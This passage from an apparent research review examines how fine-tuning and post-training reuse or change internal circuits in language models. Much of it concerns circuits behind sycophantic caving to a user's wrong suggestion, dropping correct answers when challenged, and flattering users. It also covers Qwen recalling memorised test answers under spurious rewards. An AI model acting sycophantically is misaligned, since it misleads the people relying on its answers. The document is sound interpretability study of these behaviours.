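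In another set, the final name was the repeated one, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. A name mover that had promoted the right name now lowered it and promoted the repeated name, and a head that had opposed the right name now opposed the repeated one. The same heads were still responsible for the answer, so counting shared heads would make this look like reuse, even though the model had learned to give the opposite answer.

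After retraining on the correct sentences, the model recovered its performance, the heads returned to their old roles, and the circuit ended up stronger than before the corruption. The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that never had the circuit, so it doesn't show that the old computation had survived. The researchers found a similar pattern of strengthening, corruption and recovery in a task about completing a range of years.

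These results come from one small model that could already do both tasks. The researchers looked for heads with roles that earlier work had described, which made them more likely to find those roles again. Self-repair after the loss of one name mover also grew steadily during much of the training, so ablating that head alone would increasingly understate its contribution.

### The same layers in every version

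Nepal and colleagues tested reuse at a coarser scale, in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared four versions of each: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, a distilled model (trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model) and a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each version, they set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero and tested the model on mathematics problems.

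All four versions shared critical layers (layer 23 in Qwen, layers 15 and 18 in Llama), and removing them lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. The pattern held for both easy and hard problems. Trivia questions had no such critical layers, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%.

The models remained fluent without these layers. In one example, Qwen's base model without layer 23 correctly set up a problem about reading speed but calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 made a similar error, calculating 20/8 minutes as 4 minutes. These layers may matter more for calculation than for planning a solution, though two examples are too few to tell.

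A layer can stay critical while the computation inside it changes. Each layer of this Qwen model has 28 attention heads and an MLP block with thousands of neurons. Suppose one head contributes 3 points to the margin before fine-tuning, and training moves that contribution to another head in the same layer. Removing the layer would lower the margin by 3 points both before and after fine-tuning. The drop would also be the same if the layer started getting its information from different earlier layers.

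A layer could also be critical only because it supplies a constant output, which fine-tuning would be unlikely to change. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test finer circuits. They did test attention and MLP blocks separately in the instruction-tuned models, where the MLP block accounted for nearly all of the drop at Llama's layer 18. Repeating that test in the other versions would show whether each block's contribution is also stable.

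### Shared heads and a shared direction

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, using prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised. The memorised answer then competes with the evidence in the prompt, much as a shortcut competes with the evidence for the right answer. Gupta and Gupta trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine separate runs from the same checkpoint. Five runs used reinforcement learning, three used SFT and one used DPO. SFT on conflicting passages and DPO made the model follow the prompt more often, while the reinforcement learning runs had little effect. On the test set that matched its training data, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4%.

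The researchers disabled the model's 336 heads one at a time, in the starting model and in six of the nine trained ones, and ranked the heads by the effect of disabling them. Seven or eight of the top eight were the same before and after training. In a 3-billion-parameter version, all eight were the same in each of the four trained models they examined.

An overlap like this needs a baseline. Two sets of eight heads chosen at random from 336 would share, on average,

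expected overlap = 8 × 8 / 336 ≈ 0.19 heads

This number is easy to beat, though, because some heads matter for almost every task. Gupta and Gupta therefore ran the same search on a task that asks for the remembered fact. The top eight heads for that task included none of the eight from the conflict task. Removing each set of heads confirmed that the two tasks depend on largely different heads.

| Heads removed | Drop in margin, conflict task | Drop in margin, recall task |
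|---|---|---|
| Top 8 for the conflict task | 6.76 | 0.35 |
| Top 8 for the recall task | 1.90 | 6.79 |

This is strong evidence that the overlap is specific to the skill. It is less informative for the reinforcement learning runs, because a model whose behaviour hardly changes would probably keep the same heads anyway. The models trained with conflict SFT and DPO did change their behaviour, and each kept seven of the eight heads. Even in those models, training could have altered the other 328 heads, the MLP blocks or what the shared heads output.

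Gupta and Gupta also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls the choice between prompt and memory. They estimated it from the starting model before any of the training runs, using the state h of the last token after layer 21 of 28:

d = average h when the model follows the prompt − average h when it follows memory

They then added or subtracted a multiple of d in the stream while the models were answering. The table compares the share of answers that followed the prompt with the share when a random direction of the same length was used instead.

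| Model | Intervention | With d | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | add | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| After conflict SFT | subtract | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| After DPO | subtract | 42.5% | 70.1% |

The direction still controls the behaviour after training. But the starting model followed the prompt on 46.7% of its questions without any intervention, and subtracting the direction pushed both trained models below that level, so it removed more than training had added. Subtraction might lower prompt-following in any version of the model, so the test doesn't isolate the part that training improved. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model would test this.

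Adding the direction to the starting model is a better test of how much of the gain it can explain. At the largest strength that passed the researchers' checks for side effects, this recovered 35% of DPO's gain on the same questions. A higher strength recovered 40%. The old direction therefore explains only part of the gain, and the rest must involve something that adding a fixed amount of it doesn't reproduce.

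### Shifting denominators

While testing this direction, Gupta and Gupta found an error that could affect many comparisons of this kind. They had been measuring

update rate = answers that follow the prompt / (answers that follow the prompt + answers that follow memory)

The update rate leaves out answers that don't clearly follow either the prompt or memory. An intervention can produce more of those answers, which changes the rate's denominator. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, following the prompt on 60 and memory on 30, with 10 unclear answers. After an intervention, it follows the prompt on 40 and memory on 20, with 40 unclear answers. The update rate is 67% both times, although the model follows the prompt a third less often after the intervention.

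In one of Gupta and Gupta's own tests, correcting this error changed the estimated effect of subtracting the direction from −4.0 to −16.2 percentage points. The set of questions can also shift, because the test uses only facts that the model has learned, and checking for these while the intervention is active would select different questions. Gupta and Gupta recommend choosing the questions before the intervention, counting all of them in the denominator and reporting the unclear answers separately.

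Reporting unclear answers separately matters because an intervention that simply damages the model also lowers the corrected score. For the DPO model in the table, 41% of answers were unclear with the direction subtracted, compared with 27% with a random direction. So about half of the 27.6-point drop came from additional unclear answers, and the rest came from answers that switched to memory.

Fine-tuning can lower a circuit's share of the full model's accuracy even when the circuit itself becomes more accurate. The accuracy of the box-tracking circuit's 72 heads rose from 66% to 73% in Goat-7B, but their share of the full model's accuracy fell from 100% to 89% because the full model improved more. A study of shortcuts could have the same problem with denominators if it measures what share of wrong answers follow the cue. If 40 of 50 wrong answers follow it before fine-tuning and 8 of 10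 do afterwards, the share is 80% both times, even though the model now follows the cue one-fifth as often.

### Evidence that circuits change

Two studies of supervised fine-tuning found much larger changes in circuits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on several tasks and extracted circuits throughout training. They worked with edges, the connections between individual weight matrices. The effect I(e) of an edge e is how much the output changes when the researchers replace the activation passing along it. They defined the distance between two circuits as the sum over all edges:

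circuit distance = Σₑ | I_before(e) − I_after(e) |

The researchers then rescaled the sum to compare tasks. Circuits changed on every task, including sets of questions that the model had answered perfectly before training. The researchers conclude that a circuit found before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the circuit afterwards.

They also measured how well two circuits agree when they come from the same checkpoint but different data samples. The table shows both measures for attention components in Mistral-7B. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that all edges have the same order of importance in both samples.

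| Task | Accuracy before training | Circuit distance (×10⁻⁵) | Agreement within one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 100% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Film-review sentiment | 100% | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| Ambiguous references | 100% | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| True/false logic | below 40% | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | below 40% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Grammatical agreement | below 40% | 1.89 | 0.53 |

The tasks with the largest distances are also those where two samples from one checkpoint agree least. Measurement noise could produce this pattern, because a sum of absolute differences grows with any random error in the effects. The distance between two circuits from the same checkpoint would show how much of each distance in the table is noise. Without that baseline, the table supports the claim that circuits change more on unfamiliar tasks but doesn't show how much they change.

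In a separate training experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the 800 components in the circuit they had found before fine-tuning and froze the rest. This worked no better than training 800 random components. When they instead chose components using the circuit from an already fine-tuned model, arithmetic accuracy improved substantially. So the later circuit was more useful for choosing which components to train. This doesn't necessarily mean that the skill had moved, because changing a component can help even if it didn't carry the skill before, as the edits to random heads in Alpaca-7B suggested.

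Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose tasks that models did badly at first. Pythia-1.4B solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning, and about 80% afterwards. At each stage of training, the researchers took the most important 5% of edges as the circuit and counted how many edges and components had entered or left it. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. The changes were concentrated in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. Larger models and other training methods gave similar results.

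Some of this difference between edges and components comes from how the researchers defined a circuit. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its important edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and training replaces nine of them, the head still counts as unchanged, even though almost all of its edges are new. Small changes in score can also move edges near the 5% cut-off into or out of the circuit.

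The edge changes seem to reflect something real, because they helped improve training. Wang and colleagues gave more trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most. Accuracy on the same arithmetic task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five randomly chosen layers. Like the successful experiment by Chen and colleagues, this method needs the circuit from an already fine-tuned model.

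### Why the studies disagree

The models differed in how well they could do their tasks before fine-tuning. GPT-2 small already got about 98% of the name sentences right, and LLaMA-7B could find most objects in their boxes. Pythia failed at most of its sums, so it had less of a working circuit to strengthen. The directions that control a model's behaviour show a similar difference. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stays almost the same after post-training, and researchers can use it to steer either the base or the post-trained model. The direction for refusing requests changes, and the base model's version transfers poorly to the post-trained model. A base model's training does little to encourage refusal, so post-training may have to build more of that behaviour.

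Novelty can't explain every change to a circuit, because the arithmetic training that improved box-tracking also added about 100 heads to a circuit that already worked. Whether the circuit counts as the same also depends on the unit of analysis. Training can preserve the important layers while changing the heads within them, or preserve the heads while changing the connections between them. Most of the evidence for reuse concerns heads and layers, so it is compatible with the finding that Pythia's components stayed similar while the connections between them changed.

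Connections matter especially for shortcuts. If fine-tuning makes later components disregard a shortcut head's output, a list of important heads could be identical before and after training, because the change might appear only in the connection between that head and the components that read from it.

The studies also measure overlap differently. For a circuit with two edges whose effects are 3 and 1, the table compares doubling both effects with swapping them.

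| Change | Effects after training | Edges shared | Circuit distance before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges grow stronger | 6 and 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| The edges exchange strengths | 1 and 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 |

In both cases, the number of shared edges stays the same and the circuit distance changes by the same amount, so neither measure can distinguish a stronger circuit from a reorganised one. Comparing the order of the effects would distinguish them. In GPT-2 small, training raised the margin from 3.55 to 26.83. An increase that large could produce a large circuit distance even if every head kept its role.

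The overlap between the circuits before and after fine-tuning also has to exceed the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, and 42 with the circuit for number sequences. So a 50% overlap between the circuits before and after fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the model still uses the same circuit.

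The evidence for reuse is strongest when the model already has the skill, as it does in many cases where it takes a shortcut. A model that correctly answers C until a user suggests B can evidently solve the question, so training can strengthen a circuit that already works. But some shortcuts replace a skill that the model has barely learned, as when a small transformer counts a's and adds one because it can't yet count b's. Training then has to build most of the competing pathway before that pathway can outweigh the shortcut.

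## Does post-training create the tendency to follow misleading cues?

Post-training is the series of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant. Researchers often blame it for sycophancy, because people who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer agreement, which training can then reward. Gupta and colleagues tested this explanation in *Many Biases, One Circuit* by tracking the mistaken-user shortcut across training stages. They used two pipelines with public checkpoints, Tülu 3 (built on Llama-3.1) and OLMo-2, which both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They also compared base and final versions of models from other families.

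Each multiple-choice question in the study has a version without a cue and a version with a cue for a wrong option, X. There are four main types of cue:

- A suggested answer is a remark such as "I think the answer is B".
- A prior commitment is a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model.
- A distractor fact is an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.
- A wrong few-shot example shows the same question earlier in the prompt with a wrong label.

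Two measures describe how the model responds:

caving rate = share of questions answered correctly without the cue that switch to X with it

susceptibility = P(X with the cue) − P(X without the cue)

The caving rate counts only changed answers, while susceptibility also registers smaller shifts towards X.

### A few heads behind four kinds of cue

To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched one head at a time at the last token of the prompt, replacing its output with its output on the same prompt without the cue. They then patched the eight most effective heads together on held-out questions where the cue had led the model to a wrong answer. This restored the right answer in 92% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. (The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases had also been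 used to select the heads.) The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where patching eight restored 44% and patching sixteen restored 58%.

The cue types share most of these heads. Heads selected using three cue types reversed 81% to 98% of caving on the fourth in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. But no single head was essential. In four of five models, ablating the best head found lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head.

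Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers and writers. A reader's strongest attention from the last token usually falls on the letter of the cued option. A writer attends mostly elsewhere, but patching it reverses many caved answers. There is only weak evidence that readers detect the cue and writers pass it on, as their names imply. Reader attention partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. Even without a cue, readers in the two pipelines attended most to the letter of X on 22% to 47% of the questions that the model answered with X, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly.

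The researchers tested the path itself only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching the three readers reversed 17 of 76 caved answers, but only 1 when the writers were held at their original outputs. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 answers, but only 3 when the writers were held. So the writers pass on the effects of many heads, not just those of the readers.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of longer passages that argue for a wrong option to a few "decision heads", which copy whichever option they attend to. The main decision head in Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17, is also the main writer in Llama-3.1, and the main heads in OLMo-2-7B match too. Restoring only the Llama-3 head's attention pattern from a prompt without persuasion raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 percentage points, while restoring its whole output raised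 it by 47.3. Earlier heads attend to keywords in the passage and alter the representations of the options, which changes which option the decision heads attend to.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a control without any opinion to separate the effect of the cue from answering in general. The control swaps the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered both for this change and for a user's wrong opinion, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.85. These heads seem to retrieve answers in general. A few earlier heads mattered mainly when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these "opinion heads" reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions.

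All three studies find that a cue takes effect through a few attention heads. But a head that copies the chosen option to the output will show up in the circuit for any cue, because a changed answer has to pass through it. In Llama, the main head of this kind lies in the layers where Chen and colleagues locate answer retrieval. So some of the overlap between cue types probably comes from components the model uses to answer any multiple-choice question. The opinion heads are a more specific target for testing suppression.

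### Were the heads there before post-training?

Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the aligned model. After this change, the SFT version of Tülu-3-8B caved on 81% to 82% of the prompts, up from 80%, and Gemma-2-2b caved on 95% to 99%, down from 100%. But copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers from the SFT model into the Llama base raised caving from 21% to 57%, so copied weights can change behaviour in this setup.

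The lack of change in the aligned models means that post-training did not build cue-following into these weights. It doesn't show that the heads already followed cues in the base model, because post-training could have changed their input.

An experiment on the base model gives better evidence. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question made the Llama-3.1-8B base model cave in chat format, without any change to its weights. Patching the three reader heads and three writer heads together reversed 53% of the caved answers that the turns had caused. Patching the writers alone reversed 48%, the readers alone 2%, and random sets of six heads at most 7%. The writers can therefore pass on a cue before any post-training.

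Chen and colleagues also patched heads in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. The average effect of the retrieval heads barely changed (0.117 before and 0.118 after, as a share of the difference between prompts), while that of the opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. This looks like selective strengthening of the shortcut, but the increase may be overstated. The researchers chose these ten heads for their strength after tuning, and a line fitted through all early heads gives an increase of only about a third. The prompts also differed in format, with plain text for the base model and chat format for the tuned model.

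### Why chat format misleads

A chat template wraps the prompt in markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Base models have had little training that would teach them what these markers mean, and four of the six that Gupta and colleagues tested answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format. A model can cave only on a question it first answers correctly, so these four had few chances to cave.

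This problem affected an earlier paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave base and aligned models identical prompts in chat format, which only the aligned models could use properly. The Llama base model caved on 11 question pairs, and the aligned version caved on about 5,950. In four of five families, the base model's count was between 0.2% and 4% of the aligned model's. The paper concluded that alignment largely creates the susceptibility.

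The later comparison tests both models in both formats, using only questions that both models answer correctly without the cue. The table shows the caving rates.

| Model | Chat format, base → aligned | Plain text, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0% → 62% | 70% → 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% → 37% | 71% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 48% | 75% → 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% → 15% | 51% → 19% |
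| Qwen-2.5-14B | 21% → 15% | 25% → 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% → 77% | 33% → 43% |

In plain text, post-training significantly lowered caving in four models. The increase in OLMo-2 is uncertain because it is no longer significant when caving is measured from generated text instead of letter probabilities. Plain text also isn't a neutral format, since it is unusual for an aligned model. The comparison shows that base models follow cues readily, but it can't give a single figure for how much post-training changes this tendency.

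Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints with and without the chat template in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, and found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviour. They started the model's reply with "Answer:", which probably helped the base models respond properly in chat format.

They also explain how a model can cave less when the cue is just as strong. They measured the right answer's lead over the cued option when the prompt contains no claim, and how much a claim reduces that lead. These correspond to the core evidence c and the shortcut signal s in the mistaken-user model. Post-training made the models' typical lead over the next option about 2 to 20 times larger. But the claims moved the models built on Llama-3.1 about as much as they moved the base, and strong claims moved the final versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5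 and Mistral more. Lower caving in a single prompt therefore seems to come more from stronger evidence for the right answer than from suppression of the cue.

The answer that competes with the cue doesn't necessarily reflect better knowledge, though. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed, and larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct. More confidence doesn't reliably prevent caving either. Gupta and colleagues steered models along an internal direction linked to confidence, and in the 13 settings where the steering worked, higher confidence went with less caving in seven and more caving in six.

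Post-training may create a different kind of sycophancy in conversation. Yao and colleagues let the models answer and then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the original leads were similar. In Tülu 3, the effect was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. Chen and colleagues found that models process such objections and stated opinions through largely different sets of early heads, with only four of the top ten in common. The two kinds of sycophancy could therefore plausibly have separate origins. But the base models were again working in a chat template, and they may have kept their answers just by repeating earlier text.

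### What 200 ordinary examples can do

If base models already follow cues in plain text, post-training only has to extend this behaviour to chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 updates on about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no cues. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows the cue, the fine-tuned models chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time. Tülu's SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Even with 200 examples about computer code, the rate was 81% to 91%.

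The same heads seem to be involved in caving in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fine-tuned models. Patching eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of caving in the models tuned on generic examples, and 37% to 58% in those tuned on code. The researchers also produced the behaviour in the base model without fine-tuning it. They averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' internal states on prompts without cues, then added the resulting fixed vector to the base model at one early layer. The model then chose the cued option on 87% of test prompts, compared with 18% with a random vector and 78% for the SFT model.

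A test with the eight dialogue turns suggests that the model doesn't follow misleading cues simply because training taught it to answer questions in chat format. The base model could answer 41 prompts correctly both when the turns had chat roles and when the same text appeared as plain question-and-answer pairs. It followed the misleading cue on 19 of them with chat roles but on none with plain pairs, so the ability to answer wasn't enough to produce cue-following. However, the 41 prompts came from only 11 questions, and the comparison wasn't planned in advance.

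Ordinary assistant training can therefore produce cue-following in chat format as a side effect, even without rewarding agreement. Preference training may also contribute. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO can pass on sycophancy through preference data with neutral content. How sycophantic the student model became depended strongly on the relative sycophancy of the two models that generated the data.

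### The cue grows stronger in the final stage

Gupta and colleagues compared each DPO checkpoint with the final reinforcement learning checkpoint in 13 tests across different model sizes and question sets. Susceptibility to misleading cues rose in 12 of the tests, and 11 of those increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. When the cues were suggested answers of varying strength, susceptibility rose by about 7.5 percentage points in Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, 1.5 in OLMo-2-13B and 3.1 in OLMo-2-32B. The models' confidence on questions without cues didn't fall reliably, so greater uncertainty doesn't explain the rise.

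The exception was Tülu-3-70B, where susceptibility fell by 0.1 points. But reinforcement learning had changed this model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8B model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning at that scale. The choice of training recipe also matters more than this one stage. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts from the same base model as Tülu-3-8B but is 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tülu model.

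Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers moved 61% to 73% of the stage difference, but the first controls for this result failed in Tülu. The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers must move more than twice as much as any control set that excluded both the middle and reader layers. Some random control sets moved 63% to 74%, about as much as the middle layers, and all of these sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer.

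The random sets described earlier, each of which moved less than 30% of the difference, come from a second round that excluded layer 17 in Tülu. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference in Tülu, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. Layer 17's share overlaps with that of the middle layers, presumably because layer 17 acts on information they supply. The researchers had noticed layer 17's role on the same questions, so new questions would provide a stronger test. The swap also worked on two other types of cue, moving 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases where it was measurable.

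The swap changes attention to every token, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention to the cue. To do that, the researchers scaled only the attention to the cue in the middle layers, until the reader heads in one checkpoint attended to the cued letter about as often as those in the other. This moved 75% to 99% of the difference. Scaling at the three reader heads alone moved 36% to 37% in OLMo and nothing in Tülu, so these heads can't account for most of the change.

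The researchers also swapped the queries, keys and values separately. In OLMo, swapping only the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference, and swapping only the keys moved 22% to 24%. In Tülu, the queries accounted for 46% to 50%, the keys for 35% to 45%, and the values, the content that attention passes on, for 33% to 38%. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly made later tokens attend more strongly to the cue, which is the opposite of suppression, with some change in the content they receive.

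The same layers already control the cue's effect in the base models. As the researchers raised these layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level, susceptibility in the Llama base model rose from 5 to 23 points. In the OLMo base model, it rose from 2 to 34 points and then levelled off.

### The cost of ignoring the cue

Reducing attention to a suggested answer makes a model less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also less likely to follow right ones. In Gemma-2-2b, when the remark "I think the answer is X" named the wrong option, it raised the share of answers choosing that option from 14% to 84%. Multiplying attention to the remark by 0.1 in every layer lowered the share to 31%, which removed 75% of the increase. When the remark named the right option, accuracy was 98%, and the same scaling lowered it to 67%. Accuracy was 57% with no attention to the remark,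 so the scaling removed 76% of the gain. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scaling removed 85% of the increase in wrong answers and 60% of the gain in accuracy.

The method also requires someone to mark where the cue is. A better method would weaken only unreliable cues, but the models are poor at telling them from reliable ones. Gemma-2-2b chose the cued option 71% of the time even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong. Yao and colleagues found that mentioning an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Much of the shortcut may therefore be a response to the letter itself rather than to anyone's opinion.

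### Suppression, rerouting and the limits of multiple choice

In most of these experiments, the model answers immediately with a single letter. On open trivia questions, patching the cue-following heads reversed only 15.6% of the answers where the model had caved to the cue in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.4% for the best random set of heads in Llama. Reasoning before answering lowered caving in Tülu-3-8B from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, where the model can work out the answer again, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

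The effect of the final stage is also less consistent in written answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy throughout training: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, agreeing with the user's opinions, and flattering or validating the user when giving advice.

| Pipeline and behaviour | Base | SFT | DPO | Final (RLVR) |
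|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, gives up correct answer | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Tülu 3, agrees with opinion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, validates user | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| OLMo 3, gives up correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| OLMo 3, agrees with opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| OLMo 3, validates user | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

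Much of the behaviour was in place by the end of SFT. The last stage of post-training made little difference in Tülu 3, although Tülu 3 is one of the pipelines where Gupta and colleagues found stronger cue effects. In OLMo 3, it raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points but slightly reduced validation.

In both pipelines, a little assistant training makes an existing pathway for multiple-choice cues work in chat format, and reinforcement learning then usually strengthens it. Neither pipeline shows suppression of the shortcut or rerouting around it. These results can't show what happens inside a model when post-training makes it less sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports one such case, where the update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B reduced sycophantic behaviour about tenfold. The attention heads behind the behaviour could still be identified by ablation,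 and removing their signal had a larger effect than in Llama-3.1. That fits a stronger competing pathway better than suppression, but confirming it would require the margins and a patch between the two versions.

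## Does reinforcement learning treat shortcuts differently from supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores even when the rewards do not favour correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, scored higher on standard tests after training with random rewards, rewards for format alone or rewards for wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that the model had memorised many test questions during pretraining, and that reinforcement learning made it recall the answers instead of working them out.

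Recall of this kind is a shortcut because the wording of a familiar problem predicts the stored answer, but that answer is wrong if a number in the problem changes. Problems altered in this way would be conflict items. Instead of using these, Yan and colleagues compare the model's performance on tests it has probably seen with its performance on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks.

### Surer answers, worse predictions of the questions

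To check for memorisation, the researchers gave models only the beginning of a question and measured how well they reproduced the rest and the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having seen MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and reproduced some of its questions much better after training with misleading rewards. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no such signs.

The researchers also followed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of T tokens:

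perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ) )

Here p(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to the actual token at position t. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and 2 if it is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Over 150 steps of training with rewards for wrong answers, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text, including the questions, so the rise must come from the questions. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

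Yan and colleagues call this the Perplexity Paradox and see the worse prediction of questions as a side effect of the shortcut. But Llama and OLMo also got worse at predicting the text, without any sign of recall, so misleading rewards may cause this in any model. The falling perplexity on answers is more specific to Qwen. Getting better at mathematics would also lower that perplexity, but then it should have fallen clearly on LiveMathBench as well, where it stayed high.

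### Resetting two groups of layers

To find where recall happens, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying MLP outputs restored more of the trained model's accuracy than copying attention outputs. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model's internal state to it. The copying results alone don't distinguish layers 18 to 20 from earlier layers, where copying also worked well.

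A further test used "leaked" questions, which the base model had answered incorrectly and the trained model correctly. The researchers reset the MLP weights of some layers in the trained model to their base-model values. They also tried keeping the trained weights in a few layers and resetting all the others.

| MLP weights | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
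| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 18–20 trained | | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 trained | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 trained | | 46% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers reset. On the two older tests, the resets also had little effect on questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training.

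In the last row of the table, the base model scores well above zero, which is surprising because the questions were chosen from those it had failed. It probably got many of them wrong the first time by bad luck or because of the test settings, and got them right when asked again. Training therefore added only 20 points on MATH-500 and 38 on MinervaMath. Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 60% of the gain on MATH-500 and 42% of the gain on MinervaMath.

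Layers 18 to 20 also look less special when the drop in score is divided by the number of layers reset. Resetting these three layers lowered the score by 12 points on MATH-500 and 16 on MinervaMath, or 4 and 5.3 points per layer. Resetting layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 and 10 points, or 3 and 5 per layer. The total drops are all even numbers, which suggests that each benchmark was scored on 50 questions. If so, the two resets differ by only three questions on MATH-500. Resetting three layers elsewhere in the network would show whether location matters.

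The reverse test fits the proposed circuit poorly. If layers 18 to 22 were enough for the recall, the base model with these trained layers should score above 50% on MinervaMath, but it scored 46%. Yan and colleagues take the results as evidence that the two groups of layers work together, but the combination also transferred none of the gain. Trained layers may work badly among untrained ones, as Khan and colleagues warned after copying half of Laya's layers.

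Although the score on LiveMathBench, the clean test, held steady at 70%, the resets affected questions the model had always answered correctly more than those it answered correctly only after training. The older tests showed the opposite pattern. Layers 18 to 22 therefore seem to do some ordinary mathematical work as well.

### A new circuit or an old one?

Qwen must have memorised the answers before reinforcement learning, since rewards for wrong answers can't supply right ones. By contrast, Zhu, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on half the test questions of GSM8K, using supervised data that contained the answers. In Qwen, reinforcement learning could only make existing memories easier to use. It is harder to establish whether it strengthened an old pathway or built a new trigger for it.

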